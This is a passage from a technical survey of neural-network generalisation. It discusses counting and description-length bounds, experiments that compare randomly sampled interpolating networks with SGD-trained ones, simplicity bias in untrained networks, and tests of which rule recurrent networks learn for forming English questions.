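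Let p be the probability that one random draw gives a student that computes the same function as the teacher. Such a student fits any training set the teacher labels, so guess and check needs at most about 1/p draws on average. We can pretend that someone made all these draws before seeing the data, in which case the procedure just picks the first network on a list of about 1/p that fits. A network that gets more than a share ε of new inputs wrong has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^N of fitting N random examples. With enough examples, it is unlikely that any such network on the list survives. For a labelling with two classes, Buzaglo and colleagues show that the error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

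N > [log(1/p) + 3·log(2/δ)] / ε

They require δ to be below 1/5 and p below 1/2. The number of examples depends on the logarithm of 1/p, so the bound can still be useful when p is extremely small.

We can show that p is not too small by a counting argument. Suppose each weight can have one of 16 values, including zero. The student has 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output, so it has 10 × 100 + 100 = 1,100 weights. The teacher has only 3 hidden units. To make the student compute the teacher's function, we copy the teacher's 33 weights into three of the student's units and set the outgoing weights of the other 97 units to zero. This fixes 130 weights. The other 970 can have any value, because they feed into units that no longer affect the output. At least 16^970, or about 10^1168, of the student's weight settings therefore compute the teacher's function. By comparison, only about 10^158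 settings compute a function that needs all 100 units and determines every weight up to the order of the units.

A random draw matches the 130 fixed weights with probability 16^(−130), so log(1/p) is at most 360. For an error below 5 per cent with 99 per cent probability, the formula gives about 7,500 examples. A simple bound on the whole class of students would count all 1,100 weights and give about 61,000. Drawing weights uniformly is therefore very different from drawing functions uniformly, the assumption that made learning impossible in the seven-bit table.

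The size of this effect again depends on the parametrisation. Buzaglo and colleagues also consider networks in which each unit has an extra weight that multiplies its input. This adds no new functions if weights can be any real number, because the other weights can absorb the multiplier. But setting one multiplier to zero switches off a whole unit, which leaves more of the other weights free. In networks with several layers, the penalty for a wide student then grows in proportion to its width, instead of roughly in proportion to the product of the student's and teacher's widths. A bias that we attribute to the architecture therefore comes partly from how the weights represent functions and from the distribution we draw them from.

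Nobody knows whether real tasks have narrow teachers. Buzaglo and colleagues used the size of ImageNet to calculate how small a teacher would have to be for their bound to match the test errors of two standard networks. For ResNet18, which has an error of 30 per cent, the teacher would have one eighth as many channels per layer and about 241,000 weights. For ResNet50, which has an error of 25 per cent, it would have one twentieth as many and about 159,000 weights. Networks of this size can compute complicated functions, so the estimates aren't absurd. But they acknowledge that they can't directly verify that such teachers exist, because ordinary training may fail to find one even if one exists.

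### Continuous weights and corrupted labels

The counting argument relies on weights that can take only a limited number of values, because a weight drawn from a continuous interval has zero probability of matching a particular value exactly. Buzaglo and colleagues gave a version for continuous weights, but only for two-layer networks and with an extra assumption about margins. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extended the argument to networks of any depth, with ReLU activations (which replace negative numbers by zero) and weights drawn uniformly between −M and M.

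Each copied weight can vary slightly around its value in the small network. The large network still computes nearly the same function, provided that small errors don't grow too much as they pass through the layers. Strongly negative biases switch off the extra units, because ReLU then outputs zero, so the weights leading out of these units can have any permitted value. The result is a region of weight space with positive volume, in which every setting computes almost the same function as the small network.

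The error in this theorem is the probability that, on a new input from the same source as the training data, the network's output differs from the correct one by more than a fixed tolerance τ. With high probability, the error of a random interpolating network is at most of the order of

w·d·W·D / n

up to logarithmic factors and a constant that grows with the numbers of inputs and outputs. W is the width of the large network, meaning the number of units in each layer, and D is its depth, the number of layers. The small network, which Madhow and Wang call the witness, has width w and depth d, and n is the number of training examples. The witness must come within τ/2 of the correct output on every input that can occur. Nobody has to know what the witness is, and the bound holds for the smallest one that exists.

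Suppose w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10. Then w·d·W·D is 300,000, while the large network has about 10 million weights. Doubling W doubles the bound but roughly quadruples the number of weights. However, the hidden factors are large. With ten inputs between −1 and 1, weights in the same range and a tolerance of 0.01, the exact theorem replaces the factor d = 3 with about 72, so the bound is uninformative until n exceeds 7 million times an unspecified constant. The bound is better evidence of how error scales with the size of the two networks than of the error of any particular network.

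Madhow and Wang also allow some of the training labels to be wrong. If an adversary changes m of the n labels by a limited amount, the bound becomes W·(w·D + m)·d / n, again up to logarithms. The random network still has to fit the wrong labels, which the original witness does not. Madhow and Wang therefore add a component to the witness that is zero at the uncorrupted examples and produces a spike at each corrupted one, narrow enough to hardly affect new inputs. This modified witness exists only in the proof, and the theorem doesn't imply that the random network fits the errors in the same way. The theorem also requires a wider network and a larger range of weights than before, and inputs that don't cluster too tightly along at least one dimension.

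This extension gives a useful guarantee only if the share of wrong labels is well below 1/W. For a fixed share, the upper bound on the error is roughly W times that share, even before constants and logarithms. For a network with 1,000 units per layer and 1 per cent of labels wrong, the bound is 10, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The version for a constant share also requires the depth to grow with the number of examples, n. Its guarantee holds at a particular sample size and eventually gets worse as n increases.

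Madhow and Wang call their learning rule unrealistic and say they study it to isolate the architecture's contribution. Their theorem shows that SGD isn't necessary for good generalisation when a small witness exists. Whether SGD in practice resembles random sampling is a separate question, which researchers have tested with networks small enough to sample.

### When random sampling does worse than gradient descent

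The embedding bounds get weaker as the large network gets wider. In at least one setting this deterioration is real, not just a fault of the proofs. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorisation, in which the learner reconstructs a table of numbers from a limited number of weighted sums of its entries. The true table has low rank, meaning that all its rows are combinations of a few of them. The learner represents the table as a product of several matrices, which act as the layers of a network.

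They proved that, as the width increases, guess and check gets worse until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the training data. The proof covers networks without activation functions and ones with antisymmetric activations such as tanh, so it doesn't contradict the results for ReLU networks. In a network without activations, width hurts because each entry of a product of two wide random matrices is a sum of many independent terms, so the entries behave more and more like independent draws from a bell curve. Measurements of some combinations of the entries then carry no information about the unmeasured combinations, just as the labelled rows of the seven-bit table gave no information about the others.

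Depth has the opposite effect. Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check improves with depth until it generalises perfectly, for networks without activations and with weights normalised to keep their product a constant size. A product of many random matrices tends to be close to low rank, as these problems require. Gradient descent from small random weights did well at every width and depth in their experiments, and earlier theorems had shown that it can generalise well in this setting.

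How much gradient descent contributes to good generalisation in matrix factorisation depends on the network. Replacing it with random sampling destroys good generalisation in a very wide network but makes little difference in a very deep one. This is a mathematically proven example of the kind of interaction that Lewontin described.

### The description-length bound

The results so far concern particular learning procedures. Wilson uses a bound that applies however someone found the function. Before seeing the data, we give each function h a prior probability P(h), with the probabilities adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples, every function satisfies

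true error ≤ training error + √( [log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)] / (2n) )

A standard inequality limits the chance that a single function, chosen in advance, has a training error much lower than its true error. To cover all functions at once, the proof divides the permitted failure probability δ among them in proportion to their prior probability P(h). Functions with a higher prior probability get a larger share of δ and therefore a tighter bound.

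To turn this into a statement about simplicity, Wilson sets P(h) to roughly 2^(−K), where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of h, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces h in a fixed programming language, given the architecture. Nobody can compute K in general, but the size of a compressed file that stores the trained network gives an upper limit. Suppose a network fits 50,000 training images perfectly and compresses to 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. With δ = 0.05, the bound on its true error is about 24 per cent. If the file were 20,000 bytes, the bound would exceed 100 per cent and be useless.

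The best results give informative bounds on error. Wilson cites a 2022 bound by Lotfi and colleagues under which, with at least 95 per cent probability, a network with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10. The bound is higher when the labels are random, because a network that has memorised random labels doesn't compress well. Measures of the capacity of the whole class of networks can't separate real from random labels, because the class is the same in both cases.

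However, an upper bound doesn't rank functions by their true error. If two networks fit the same data and have bounds of 24 and 30 per cent, the second may still have the lower true error. The bound also doesn't predict that training will find a function that compresses well. We learn this by training the network and measuring the size of the compressed file.

### How simplicity depends on the language

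Wilson's theorem holds for any prior, including one that favours functions most people would call complicated. To use it to argue for simplicity, we have to choose a language for measuring description length. In the seven-bit table, one function outputs yes if most of the bits are 1, and another outputs yes if the number of 1s is odd. Which of them has the shorter description depends on whether the language has a built-in instruction for majority or for parity.

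The usual reply is the invariance theorem, but *The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) points out that the theorem settles little. Any general-purpose language can simulate any other with a translation program, so switching languages changes the length of any function's shortest description by at most the length of that program. If the program is 500 bits long, two functions with descriptions of 200 and 260 bits can still swap places. Muhlstein proves that for any finite set of functions that fit the data, and any ordering of them, there is a language in which that is their order of simplicity, however many observations there are. Nor can we settle the order by choosing the simplest language, because each language is the simplest when we use it to describe the others.

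Which solution has the smaller norm also depends on the coordinates. In the regression example, the squared norms of (1, 2) and (0.14, 2.43) are 5 and about 5.9. Measured in terms of w1 and v, they are about 1.44 and 0.68, so each solution is the simplest in the coordinates that produced it. Counting parameters is no more reliable. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention the family of curves sin(αx), which has one parameter but can match any yes/no labelling of arbitrarily many suitably chosen points.

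None of this makes Wilson's bound false, as long as we fix the language before seeing the data, but it does affect what the bound explains. In any language, fewer than 2^1001 functions can have descriptions of 1,000 bits or less. If one of them fits 50,000 examples, the fit is unlikely to be luck. The same argument would work for any other list of 2^1001 functions written down in advance, however complicated they were. The shortness of the list protects against overfitting, whether or not the functions on it are simple in any further sense.

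### Whether a theorem connects simplicity to generalisation

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem supports the final step in explanations of generalisation based on simplicity. Researchers who give these explanations identify a preference among the functions that fit the data, such as one for small norms, interpret it as a preference for simplicity, and then assume that simple functions predict well. Classical theory does have a theorem, but it concerns the capacity of a whole class of functions, so a small class made up entirely of complicated functions would get the same guarantee as an equally small class of simple ones.

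Compression bounds apply to individual functions, but Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the prior has to suit the problem, as they do for other bounds that use a prior. Wilson's bound still relates a property of a single function to its generalisation gap, assuming only that the examples are independent and come from one source. The claim that no such theorem exists is therefore a little too strong. However, the property is the function's place on a list drawn up in advance, and calling it simplicity adds nothing to the proof. We need a further assumption about the problem to explain why a function near the top of the list should fit the data at all.

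Classical theory also needs an assumption here, as Sterkenburg and colleagues acknowledge. Small capacity guarantees that training error is close to true error, but both will be high if the class contains no good function. The no-free-lunch theorems rule out any guarantee of low true error that holds for every problem. It would therefore be unreasonable to reject an explanation merely because it assumes something about the world. The explanation should be judged by how specific that assumption is and whether anyone can check it.

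Judged in this way, the theorem of Madhow and Wang narrows the gap in two respects. It derives the preference for functions with small networks from the volume of weights that compute them, where other accounts observe a preference and then name it. It also leaves less freedom in the choice of language. The relevant measure is the size of the smallest ReLU network that approximates the function, so nobody can pick a measure afterwards to suit the result. (A different architecture or distribution of weights would give a different measure, but these are part of the learner and we can specify them in advance.)

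The rest of the gap lies in the premise that a small witness exists. If the smallest witness is nearly as large as the network itself, the bound guarantees almost nothing. Madhow and Wang show that some general assumptions about the target do guarantee a witness. For a target that is smooth to degree β and has p inputs, their bound on the average error shrinks as n^(−β/(β + 2p)). With β = 2 and p = 10, halving the bound takes 2,048 times as many examples. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so at the same degree of smoothness, halving the bound would take 2^3073 times as many. If random interpolating networks can learn such images from 50,000 examples, the theorem can explain this only if the images have far more structure than smoothness, and checking that would require examining the data.

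Finding a small network that does the task well would be good evidence for the premise, but searching for one and failing would be little evidence against it, for the reason Buzaglo and colleagues give about ordinary training. Finding the network would also not settle how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose again that the seventh bit is 0 in every training and test example. Any function that is right whenever that bit is 0 then has zero error by the theorem's definition, whatever it does when the bit is 1. Counting weights might well show that some of these functions are far more probable than others, but one would have to do the counting for those particular functions.

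## Experiments that replace training with random sampling of networks

Researchers can also run guess and check, the procedure behind the proofs about random interpolating networks, on a computer if the training set is small enough. They collect a few hundred randomly drawn networks that fit every training example, and compare their average test accuracy with that of networks with the same architecture trained on the same examples with SGD. If the sampled networks do well on new inputs, researchers usually credit the architecture, and attribute any further accuracy of the trained networks to optimiser bias.

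### The prior over functions

Random weights make some functions more likely than others, even in a single unit. Suppose the unit has two inputs, each −1 or 1, and outputs yes when w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is positive. We draw w1, w2 and b uniformly between −1 and 1. The unit then outputs no for every input with probability 1/12, and outputs yes only when both inputs are 1 with probability 1/16. No choice of weights makes it output yes exactly when the inputs differ. Now suppose the training data label every input except (1, 1) as no. Only the constant function and the "both inputs" function fit these data. Guess and check ends with the constant function, and so predicts no for (1, 1), with probability 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

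Discarding the draws that don't fit applies Bayes' rule to the prior over functions, which is the probability that random weights compute each function. If we drew b from a wider range, constant functions would become more common under this prior.

Valle-Pérez and colleagues argued in 2019 that the prior of a deep network is very uneven and favours simple functions. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reports that the probabilities of functions vary by orders of magnitude, and that theory and experiments suggest they fall exponentially as the functions' descriptions get longer. If each extra bit of description halved the probability, a function that took 20 more bits to describe would be about a million times less likely.

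A skewed prior explains the behaviour of trained networks only if the functions SGD finds reflect that prior. Mingard and colleagues (2021) argue that they largely do in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, describe the claim as being that SGD approximately samples functions by Bayes' rule, with the distribution of functions that randomly initialised networks compute as the prior. If so, most of the bias is in place before training starts.

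Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the approximation behind this result requires infinitely wide networks. The word "almost" also allows large discrepancies for individual functions. When probabilities range over many orders of magnitude, the frequencies of SGD's solutions could follow them closely overall even if SGD found one particular function ten times as often as the prior implies. That would matter little for average accuracy but a lot when comparing two specific functions.

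### The volume hypothesis

Another line of work started from evidence that the choice of optimiser seems to matter less than expected. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) trained an image network with 11 gradient methods and 2 methods that don't use gradients. All 13 produced networks that generalised far better than a linear model, and they concluded that the shape of the loss function explains much of this generalisation. However, the 13 optimisers could share a bias. Guess and check is a better test because it samples weights at random instead of moving through the space of weights.

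*Loss Landscapes are all you need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) first showed in a toy example that bad solutions exist, by training networks to fit 11 examples while deliberately getting five test examples wrong. Ordinary SGD doesn't end up with such solutions. To test whether SGD itself is the reason, Chiang and colleagues trained networks with several optimisers that don't use gradients, including guess and check. These methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's on small training sets, where they are practical.

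The proposed explanation is the volume hypothesis. We can treat a network with 1,000 weights as a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. The hypothesis says that, among the networks that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more volume in this space than those that generalise badly. If so, almost any procedure that finds a fit would probably find one that generalises well, and SGD's own bias would be secondary.

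Pakman and colleagues call volume "either tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation. Whether a region generalises well depends on the task's correct labels for new inputs. If we changed those labels and left the training set alone, every region would keep its volume, but its test accuracy could change. Pakman and colleagues prefer to start from simplicity bias, which they regard as a well-defined property of the prior. We would still need to explain why simple functions match the task.

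### How large starting weights hid the effect of SGD

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and traced the apparent tie to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, both for the sampled networks and for the start of SGD. This range makes no difference to the sampled networks, because in a ReLU network of the kind they used, multiplying one layer's weights by ten multiplies the output by ten and leaves every classification the same. But the range does affect SGD. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is already close to zero once the network classifies every training example correctly. The gradient is then tiny, and training practically stops while the boundary between the classes is still close to some of the training images.

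Their main example uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They took eight images of 0 and eight of 7, trained 2,000 small convolutional networks on these 16 images with SGD, and sampled another 2,000 that fit them. With the earlier starting weights, the trained networks averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy on 2,008 test images and the sampled networks averaged 82.8 per cent. With a standard initialisation, which scales each layer's weights to suit its size, the trained networks averaged 96.3 per cent, while the sampled networks' average barely changed.

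Replacing sampling with SGD added 0.8 points in one version of the experiment and about 13.5 in the other, although both versions used the same architecture, training images and optimiser. The size of the optimiser's effect therefore depends on the initialisation, and neither number measures SGD's contribution in general.

Peleg and Hein also used SGD to train 500 sampled networks that already fit all 16 images. Nearly all of them improved, and the average rose from 82.5 to 95 per cent. Each network serves as its own control, so this is a cleaner intervention than comparing two separate groups. It shows that SGD does something useful beyond finding a fit.

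It is less clear that all of the improvement is bias in the strict sense. Sampled and trained networks tie on training errors, but SGD keeps lowering the loss after eliminating them. The trained networks may therefore fit the data better, as in the earlier example of two classifiers with equal errors and very different confidence. Raw loss is a poor test of this because enlarging the weights lowers it without changing any answer. Peleg and Hein therefore divided each network's output by an estimate of how steeply it can change with the input. The adjusted loss reflects how far the training images are from the decision boundary, and properly initialised SGD reached a much lower adjusted loss than sampling. The difference was so large that comparing sampled and trained networks with equal adjusted loss was essentially impossible.

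In the one partial comparison they found, networks trained for a single pass through the data had adjusted losses similar to those of the sampled networks but still did better on new images. So at least some of SGD's advantage remains when the fit is about equal. A more complete test would make guess and check reject every network whose boundary runs too close to a training image, but this would require many more draws. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their proof that sampling gets worse with width. The proof fixes the level of training loss that counts as fitting, and leaves open whether a stricter level would make guess and check work well at any given width.

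The 82.8 per cent figure is also hard to interpret. It is far above chance, but 0s and 7s look very different, and many simple methods might do as well with 16 examples. Testing other kinds of learner on the same images would help show whether the result depends on something peculiar to neural networks.

### Why the tasks are so small

If a function's answers were coin flips, it would fit 16 yes/no labels once in 65,536 draws and 32 labels once in 4.3 billion. For real networks, the cost depends on how well the sampled networks generalise. Suppose 1,000 sampled networks fit the first 16 images, and 828 of them also classify the next image correctly. Then 828 of them fit all 17. In general,

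P(fit n + 1 examples) = P(fit n examples) × (share of the networks fitting n examples that get the next one right)

The last factor, averaged over possible next examples, is the test accuracy of the sampled networks. At 82.8 per cent accuracy, each new example makes the search about 1.2 times as long, rather than twice as long.

This relation provides evidence of architectural bias that doesn't depend on SGD. Peleg and Hein report results for randomly sampled networks that fit 128 images of 0s and 7s. If every labelling were equally likely, finding one such network would take about 10^38 draws. The experiment was possible only because the networks' prior gives the correct labelling of these images a much higher probability than a uniform prior would.

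The number of draws needed still grows exponentially with the number of training examples. If sampled networks had an accuracy of 70 per cent, fitting 600 examples would take about 10^46 times as many draws as fitting 300. Peleg and Hein therefore used only pairs of classes and, in their main experiments, at most 32 examples. Many very different functions fit so few examples, so we should expect any bias to matter most here. Their results are poor evidence of how much the optimiser or the architecture matters when a network learns from a million images.

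### Whether width and depth act through separate causes

Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the networks. Their main architecture ranged from 269 to 43,746 weights on MNIST, and they also tested a fully connected network and a small residual network, on both digits and photographs. Widening the networks improved test accuracy when they were trained with SGD, but hardly changed it when they were sampled. With more depth, the sampled networks did consistently worse, and the trained ones did worse or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein attributed the benefit of width to the bias of SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. They limited the claim about depth to small training sets, since deeper networks often do better when there is plenty of data.

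Chiang and colleagues reported that width helps sampled networks. They compared networks with the same loss after dividing the output by the size of the weights. When Peleg and Hein used their own adjustment, the sampled networks got worse with width at a given loss. The plain average, which involves no adjustment, stayed about the same. Which architecture appears to have the better bias can therefore depend on how fit is measured.

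The split between width and depth assumes that when sampled and trained networks respond alike to a change, the response is due to the architecture, and when they respond differently, the difference is due to the optimiser. The width result shows that this is too simple. Widening the network helped only when it was trained with SGD, and SGD's advantage was larger in wide networks. This is an interaction, so giving all the credit to SGD is a convention. One could equally say that width makes the architecture more suitable for SGD. The narrowest network was capable of doing well, because with 400 training examples SGD found weights for it that generalised much better.

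For depth, the rule assumes that equal responses have the same cause. An extra layer changes both the prior over functions and every step of SGD, which computes the gradient by working backwards through the layers. Sampled networks could therefore get worse because of the prior and trained networks because of the gradients, and the losses could match by coincidence. Whether the responses are equal also depends on the scale. Suppose an extra layer lowers the accuracy of sampled networks from 80 to 70 per cent and that of trained networks from 96 to 86 (these numbers are invented). Both groups lose ten points, but the sampled networks make 1.5 times as many errors as before and the trained ones make 3.5 times as many.

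Perhaps a shared cause is still the more natural guess when the same pattern appears across several architectures and datasets. But the pattern does not hold on easy pairs such as 0 and 7, where SGD kept its accuracy in deeper networks while sampling did not. Peleg and Hein say that SGD compensates for the extra complexity in these cases. If so, the effect of depth depends on the optimiser and the task.

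### Simplicity in untrained networks

Guess and check measures architectural bias through test accuracy, whereas Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, directly examined the functions that random networks compute, without training data. They drew the weights at random, evaluated the network at regularly spaced points of its input space, and measured how complicated the resulting pattern was. One measure breaks the pattern into waves and takes their average frequency, so smooth functions score low. Another fits polynomials, and a third measures how much a standard compression method shortens the list of outputs. The three measures agreed closely.

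Nearly all random networks with ReLU activations computed simple functions by these measures, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh or sine activations, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, kept complexity low, and layer normalisation, which rescales the signal inside the network, removed the influence of weight size. Multiplying internal signals together raised complexity, while changing the network's width had no effect on it.

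Simplicity bias therefore comes from particular components that people can add to a network or remove. Earlier work on priors might have suggested that it was a general property of neural networks. Teney and colleagues built a network without it, whose weights directly set the strengths of waves of different frequencies. With random weights, its outputs looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it like any other network, but it was practically useless. This is good evidence against the idea that gradient descent will supply a useful bias whatever the architecture. They also found that unusual architectures with a bias towards complex functions can do better on some tasks, such as arithmetic with remainders.

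Peleg and Hein found that deeper random networks fit the training labels less often, and took this as a sign that deeper networks compute more complex functions. But Teney and colleagues found no increase in complexity with depth for ReLU networks. Both results could hold if deeper networks more often give nearly the same answer to every image. Such a network computes a very simple function, but it can't fit eight 0s and eight 7s. Peleg and Hein mention that random networks can have this tendency. Teney and colleagues also measured complexity mostly in networks with two inputs, so their results may not apply to images with hundreds of pixels.

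### Larger training sets

Yang and colleagues (2026) used a method from molecular physics to estimate volumes for larger training sets, and reached a conclusion closer to that of Chiang and colleagues. Pakman and colleagues report that the typical network with a low training loss often did as well as carefully tuned SGD or better, though in one case this advantage disappeared in wide networks. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, had found something similar in a toy problem with points on a spiral: the typical network that fit the data had very high test accuracy. Pakman and colleagues suspected that training set size explained the disagreement with Peleg and Hein, so they studied sizes in between.

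The experiment used networks whose weights are all either 1 or −1, so the number of possible networks is finite. It used the Wang–Landau algorithm to estimate how many of these networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm takes a random walk among networks, flipping a few weights at a time, and keeps a running estimate of the count for each combination. Every visit to a combination raises its estimate, and the walk is less likely to accept a move to a combination with a higher estimate. Moves to common combinations therefore become less likely, until the walk visits all combinations about equally often. If one combination contains 1,000 times as many networks as another, the walk visits both equally often only when the estimate for the larger one is about 1,000 times as high. The algorithm then repeats the process with smaller adjustments to the estimates. The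 longest run took 645 hours.

The table shows test accuracy for the basic network, which has about 76,000 weights. Each dataset has ten classes, digits in MNIST and clothing in Fashion-MNIST, so random guessing would get 10 per cent right. Full-batch gradient descent uses all the training examples for every step, whereas SGD uses a few.

| Data | Training examples | Sampling | SGD | Full-batch gradient descent |
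|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 56.3% | 58.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 69.4% | 76.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 75.7% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues compared training with sampling across three networks, two datasets and two training methods. The advantage of training shrank in all 12 comparisons as the number of examples rose from 30 to 300. From 300 to 600, it shrank in eight and grew in four. They conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce and that architectural bias matters more as data accumulate. *How abundant are good interpolators?* (2026) supports the conclusion about scarce data with a proof that, when there are few examples relative to the number of dimensions, typical interpolating models do worse than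 the one gradient descent finds.

The second half is more doubtful, because differences in accuracy tend to shrink as every method gets closer to 100 per cent. On MNIST, the basic network made 1.7 times as many errors with sampling as with full-batch gradient descent when there were 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many when there were 600. The ratio also rose for the deeper and wider networks on MNIST, although it fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. So on MNIST, whether full-batch training loses its advantage depends on whether we compare differences in accuracy or ratios of error rates.

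Sampled and trained networks could converge as examples are added because the data matter more and both kinds of bias matter less, so convergence wouldn't show that the architecture had become the main cause of generalisation. More examples rule out more functions, and the remaining functions agree more often on new inputs of the same kind. In the Bayesian equation, the likelihood ratio eventually outweighs any prior odds that aren't extreme. Testing a method unrelated to neural networks as well would help to distinguish these explanations. If it also converged on the same accuracy, there would be little reason to credit the architecture.

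The experiment also makes it harder to assign the optimiser a single contribution. With 600 MNIST examples, the basic network gained 6.7 points when SGD replaced sampling and another 6.8 when full-batch gradient descent replaced SGD. The choice between the two training methods therefore mattered about as much as the choice between SGD and sampling. Pakman and colleagues add that binary weights differ from the continuous weights of ordinary networks, so these numbers may not transfer.

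Even the direction of an architecture's effect on sampled networks varies from one study to another:

| Study | Setting | More width | More depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein | Two classes of image, few examples | Little change | Worse |
| Pakman and colleagues | Ten classes of image, binary weights | Slightly better in most cases | Mixed |
| Alexander and colleagues | Reconstructing a low-rank table of numbers | Worse, down to chance | Better |

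Depth also helped on Zhang's spiral. The settings differ in too many ways to say which difference is responsible, but a general claim such as "depth gives a worse architectural bias" doesn't hold in all of them. In the low-rank problem, what depth favours clearly matches what the task needs, but nobody has identified an equally clear match on images.

### Measuring how much bias a task requires

Sampling also suggests a way to measure bias in bits. Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, start from a chosen distribution of models and define the bias required to reach a test error of ε as

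required bias = −log₂ P(a model drawn from the distribution has a test error of at most ε)

If one model in 1,024 is good enough, the task requires 10 bits of inductive bias, because picking out the good models takes that much information. Defining the required bias relative to a starting distribution and a target is better than asking how much bias a task needs in the abstract.

They compared two distributions of models that had already learned from the training data, one of smooth random functions from a Gaussian process and one of nine-layer fully connected networks. For fixed target errors, they estimated that MNIST required 2,568 bits of inductive bias with the smooth functions and 37.6 bits with the networks. For CIFAR-10, the figures were 2,670 and 327.3. They infer that choosing to use neural networks supplies a great deal of useful bias, more than choosing between particular architectures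 does.

We can't attribute this saving to the architecture alone, because the sampled networks came from gradient descent. The 37.6 bits are what the task still requires after the effects of both the architecture and the optimiser. Isolating the architecture would require sampling networks by guess and check, which is impossible for training sets of this size.

The larger values also rest on extrapolation. A requirement of 327.3 bits means that fewer than one network in 10^98 reaches the target error, so no sample will contain one. Boopathy and colleagues instead fitted a curve to the test errors of the networks they did train and calculated how much of it lies below the target. A small error in the curve's shape could change the result enormously. The same method gave AlexNet 0 bits on CIFAR-10, which implies that a typical network in their sample did at least as well. That is hard to reconcile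 with the results of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, whose AlexNet did far better on the same photographs than their fully connected network.

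## Experiments that change the architecture, initial weights or optimiser and keep the data fixed

Random sampling involves no training, which limits it to small networks and few examples. Researchers can instead train networks in the usual way on the same data and change one component, such as the architecture, the initial weights or the optimiser. If the networks then behave differently on new inputs, that component made a difference in that setting. Networks with equal test accuracy can still compute different functions, so the cleanest experiments use training data that fit two known rules, then test the networks on inputs where the rules disagree.

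### Two rules for forming a question

To turn "the zebra does chuckle" into a question, an English speaker moves "does" to the front. From sentences like this one, a learner could conclude either that the first auxiliary (a helping verb such as "do" or "does") moves or that the main clause's auxiliary moves. Noam Chomsky claimed that children rarely hear sentences that show which rule is correct, yet all learn the main-clause rule. He inferred that humans have an innate bias towards rules based on sentence structure.

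McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, tested neural networks on the same problem. In one training example, both rules turn "the newts do see my yak who does fly" into "do the newts see my yak who does fly?" For a typical test sentence, "your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", the main-clause rule gives "do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" and the word-order rule gives "don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" Training included sentences of this shape only in a second task, which was to repeat a sentence unchanged. The first word of the output shows which rule a network follows, and most networks began with one of the two auxiliaries more than 98 per cent of the time.

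The networks were recurrent, which means they read a sentence word by word and update a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the sentence so far. McCoy and colleagues compared three kinds of recurrent unit, the component that updates the hidden state: the simple recurrent network (SRN), the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and long short-term memory (LSTM). They combined each with no attention, location-based attention or content-based attention. Attention lets the network look back at earlier states while it writes its output, and only the content-based kind takes into account what those states contain when it selects positions. They trained every combination from 100 random sets of initial weights. The table shows the median share of test questions that began with the main-clause auxiliary.

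| Recurrent unit | No attention | Location-based attention | Content-based attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | Failed the ordinary test | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

All three networks with content-based attention had a median accuracy of 100 per cent on new sentences of the same kinds as the training sentences. These scores do not show that one network mostly follows the main-clause rule and another almost never does.

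In this table, the effect of attention depends on the recurrent unit, so we can't isolate an effect of attention alone. Replacing location-based with content-based attention raises the share of main-clause answers by 21 points in the SRN but lowers it by 61 points in the GRU. This is another case of Lewontin's interaction, which affects which rule a network learns as well as how accurate it is.

A narrower change, adding or removing a limit on the unit's state, had a more consistent effect. A GRU keeps the numbers in its hidden state between −1 and 1, whereas an LSTM has a second state without limits. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the unlimited state made the word-order rule easier to learn, because a network can use it to count words and so track their order. With location-based attention, removing the limit from the GRU lowered its share of main-clause answers from 78 to 54 per cent,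 and adding one to the LSTM raised its share from 5 to 43 per cent. The limit therefore explains part of the difference between the two units, but a gap of 35 points remains when both have it.

### Whether the networks had a bias towards sentence structure

McCoy and colleagues used a second task to test whether the GRU with location-based attention has a bias towards sentence structure. In this task, the network puts a past-tense sentence into the present. "My zebra by the yaks swam" should become "my zebra by the yaks swims", because the subject, "zebra", is singular. A rule based on word order makes the verb agree with the nearest noun, "yaks", and gives "swim". The training sentences again fitted both rules.

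Every network in the table that passed the ordinary test now followed the nearest noun, with a median of at most 4 per cent correct main verbs on the disputed sentences. The GRU that had scored 78 per cent on questions scored 0. Its architecture had certainly affected how it formed questions, but a general preference for sentence structure cannot have been the reason, although the question task alone would have seemed to support that explanation well. McCoy and colleagues say they don't know what the relevant bias is.

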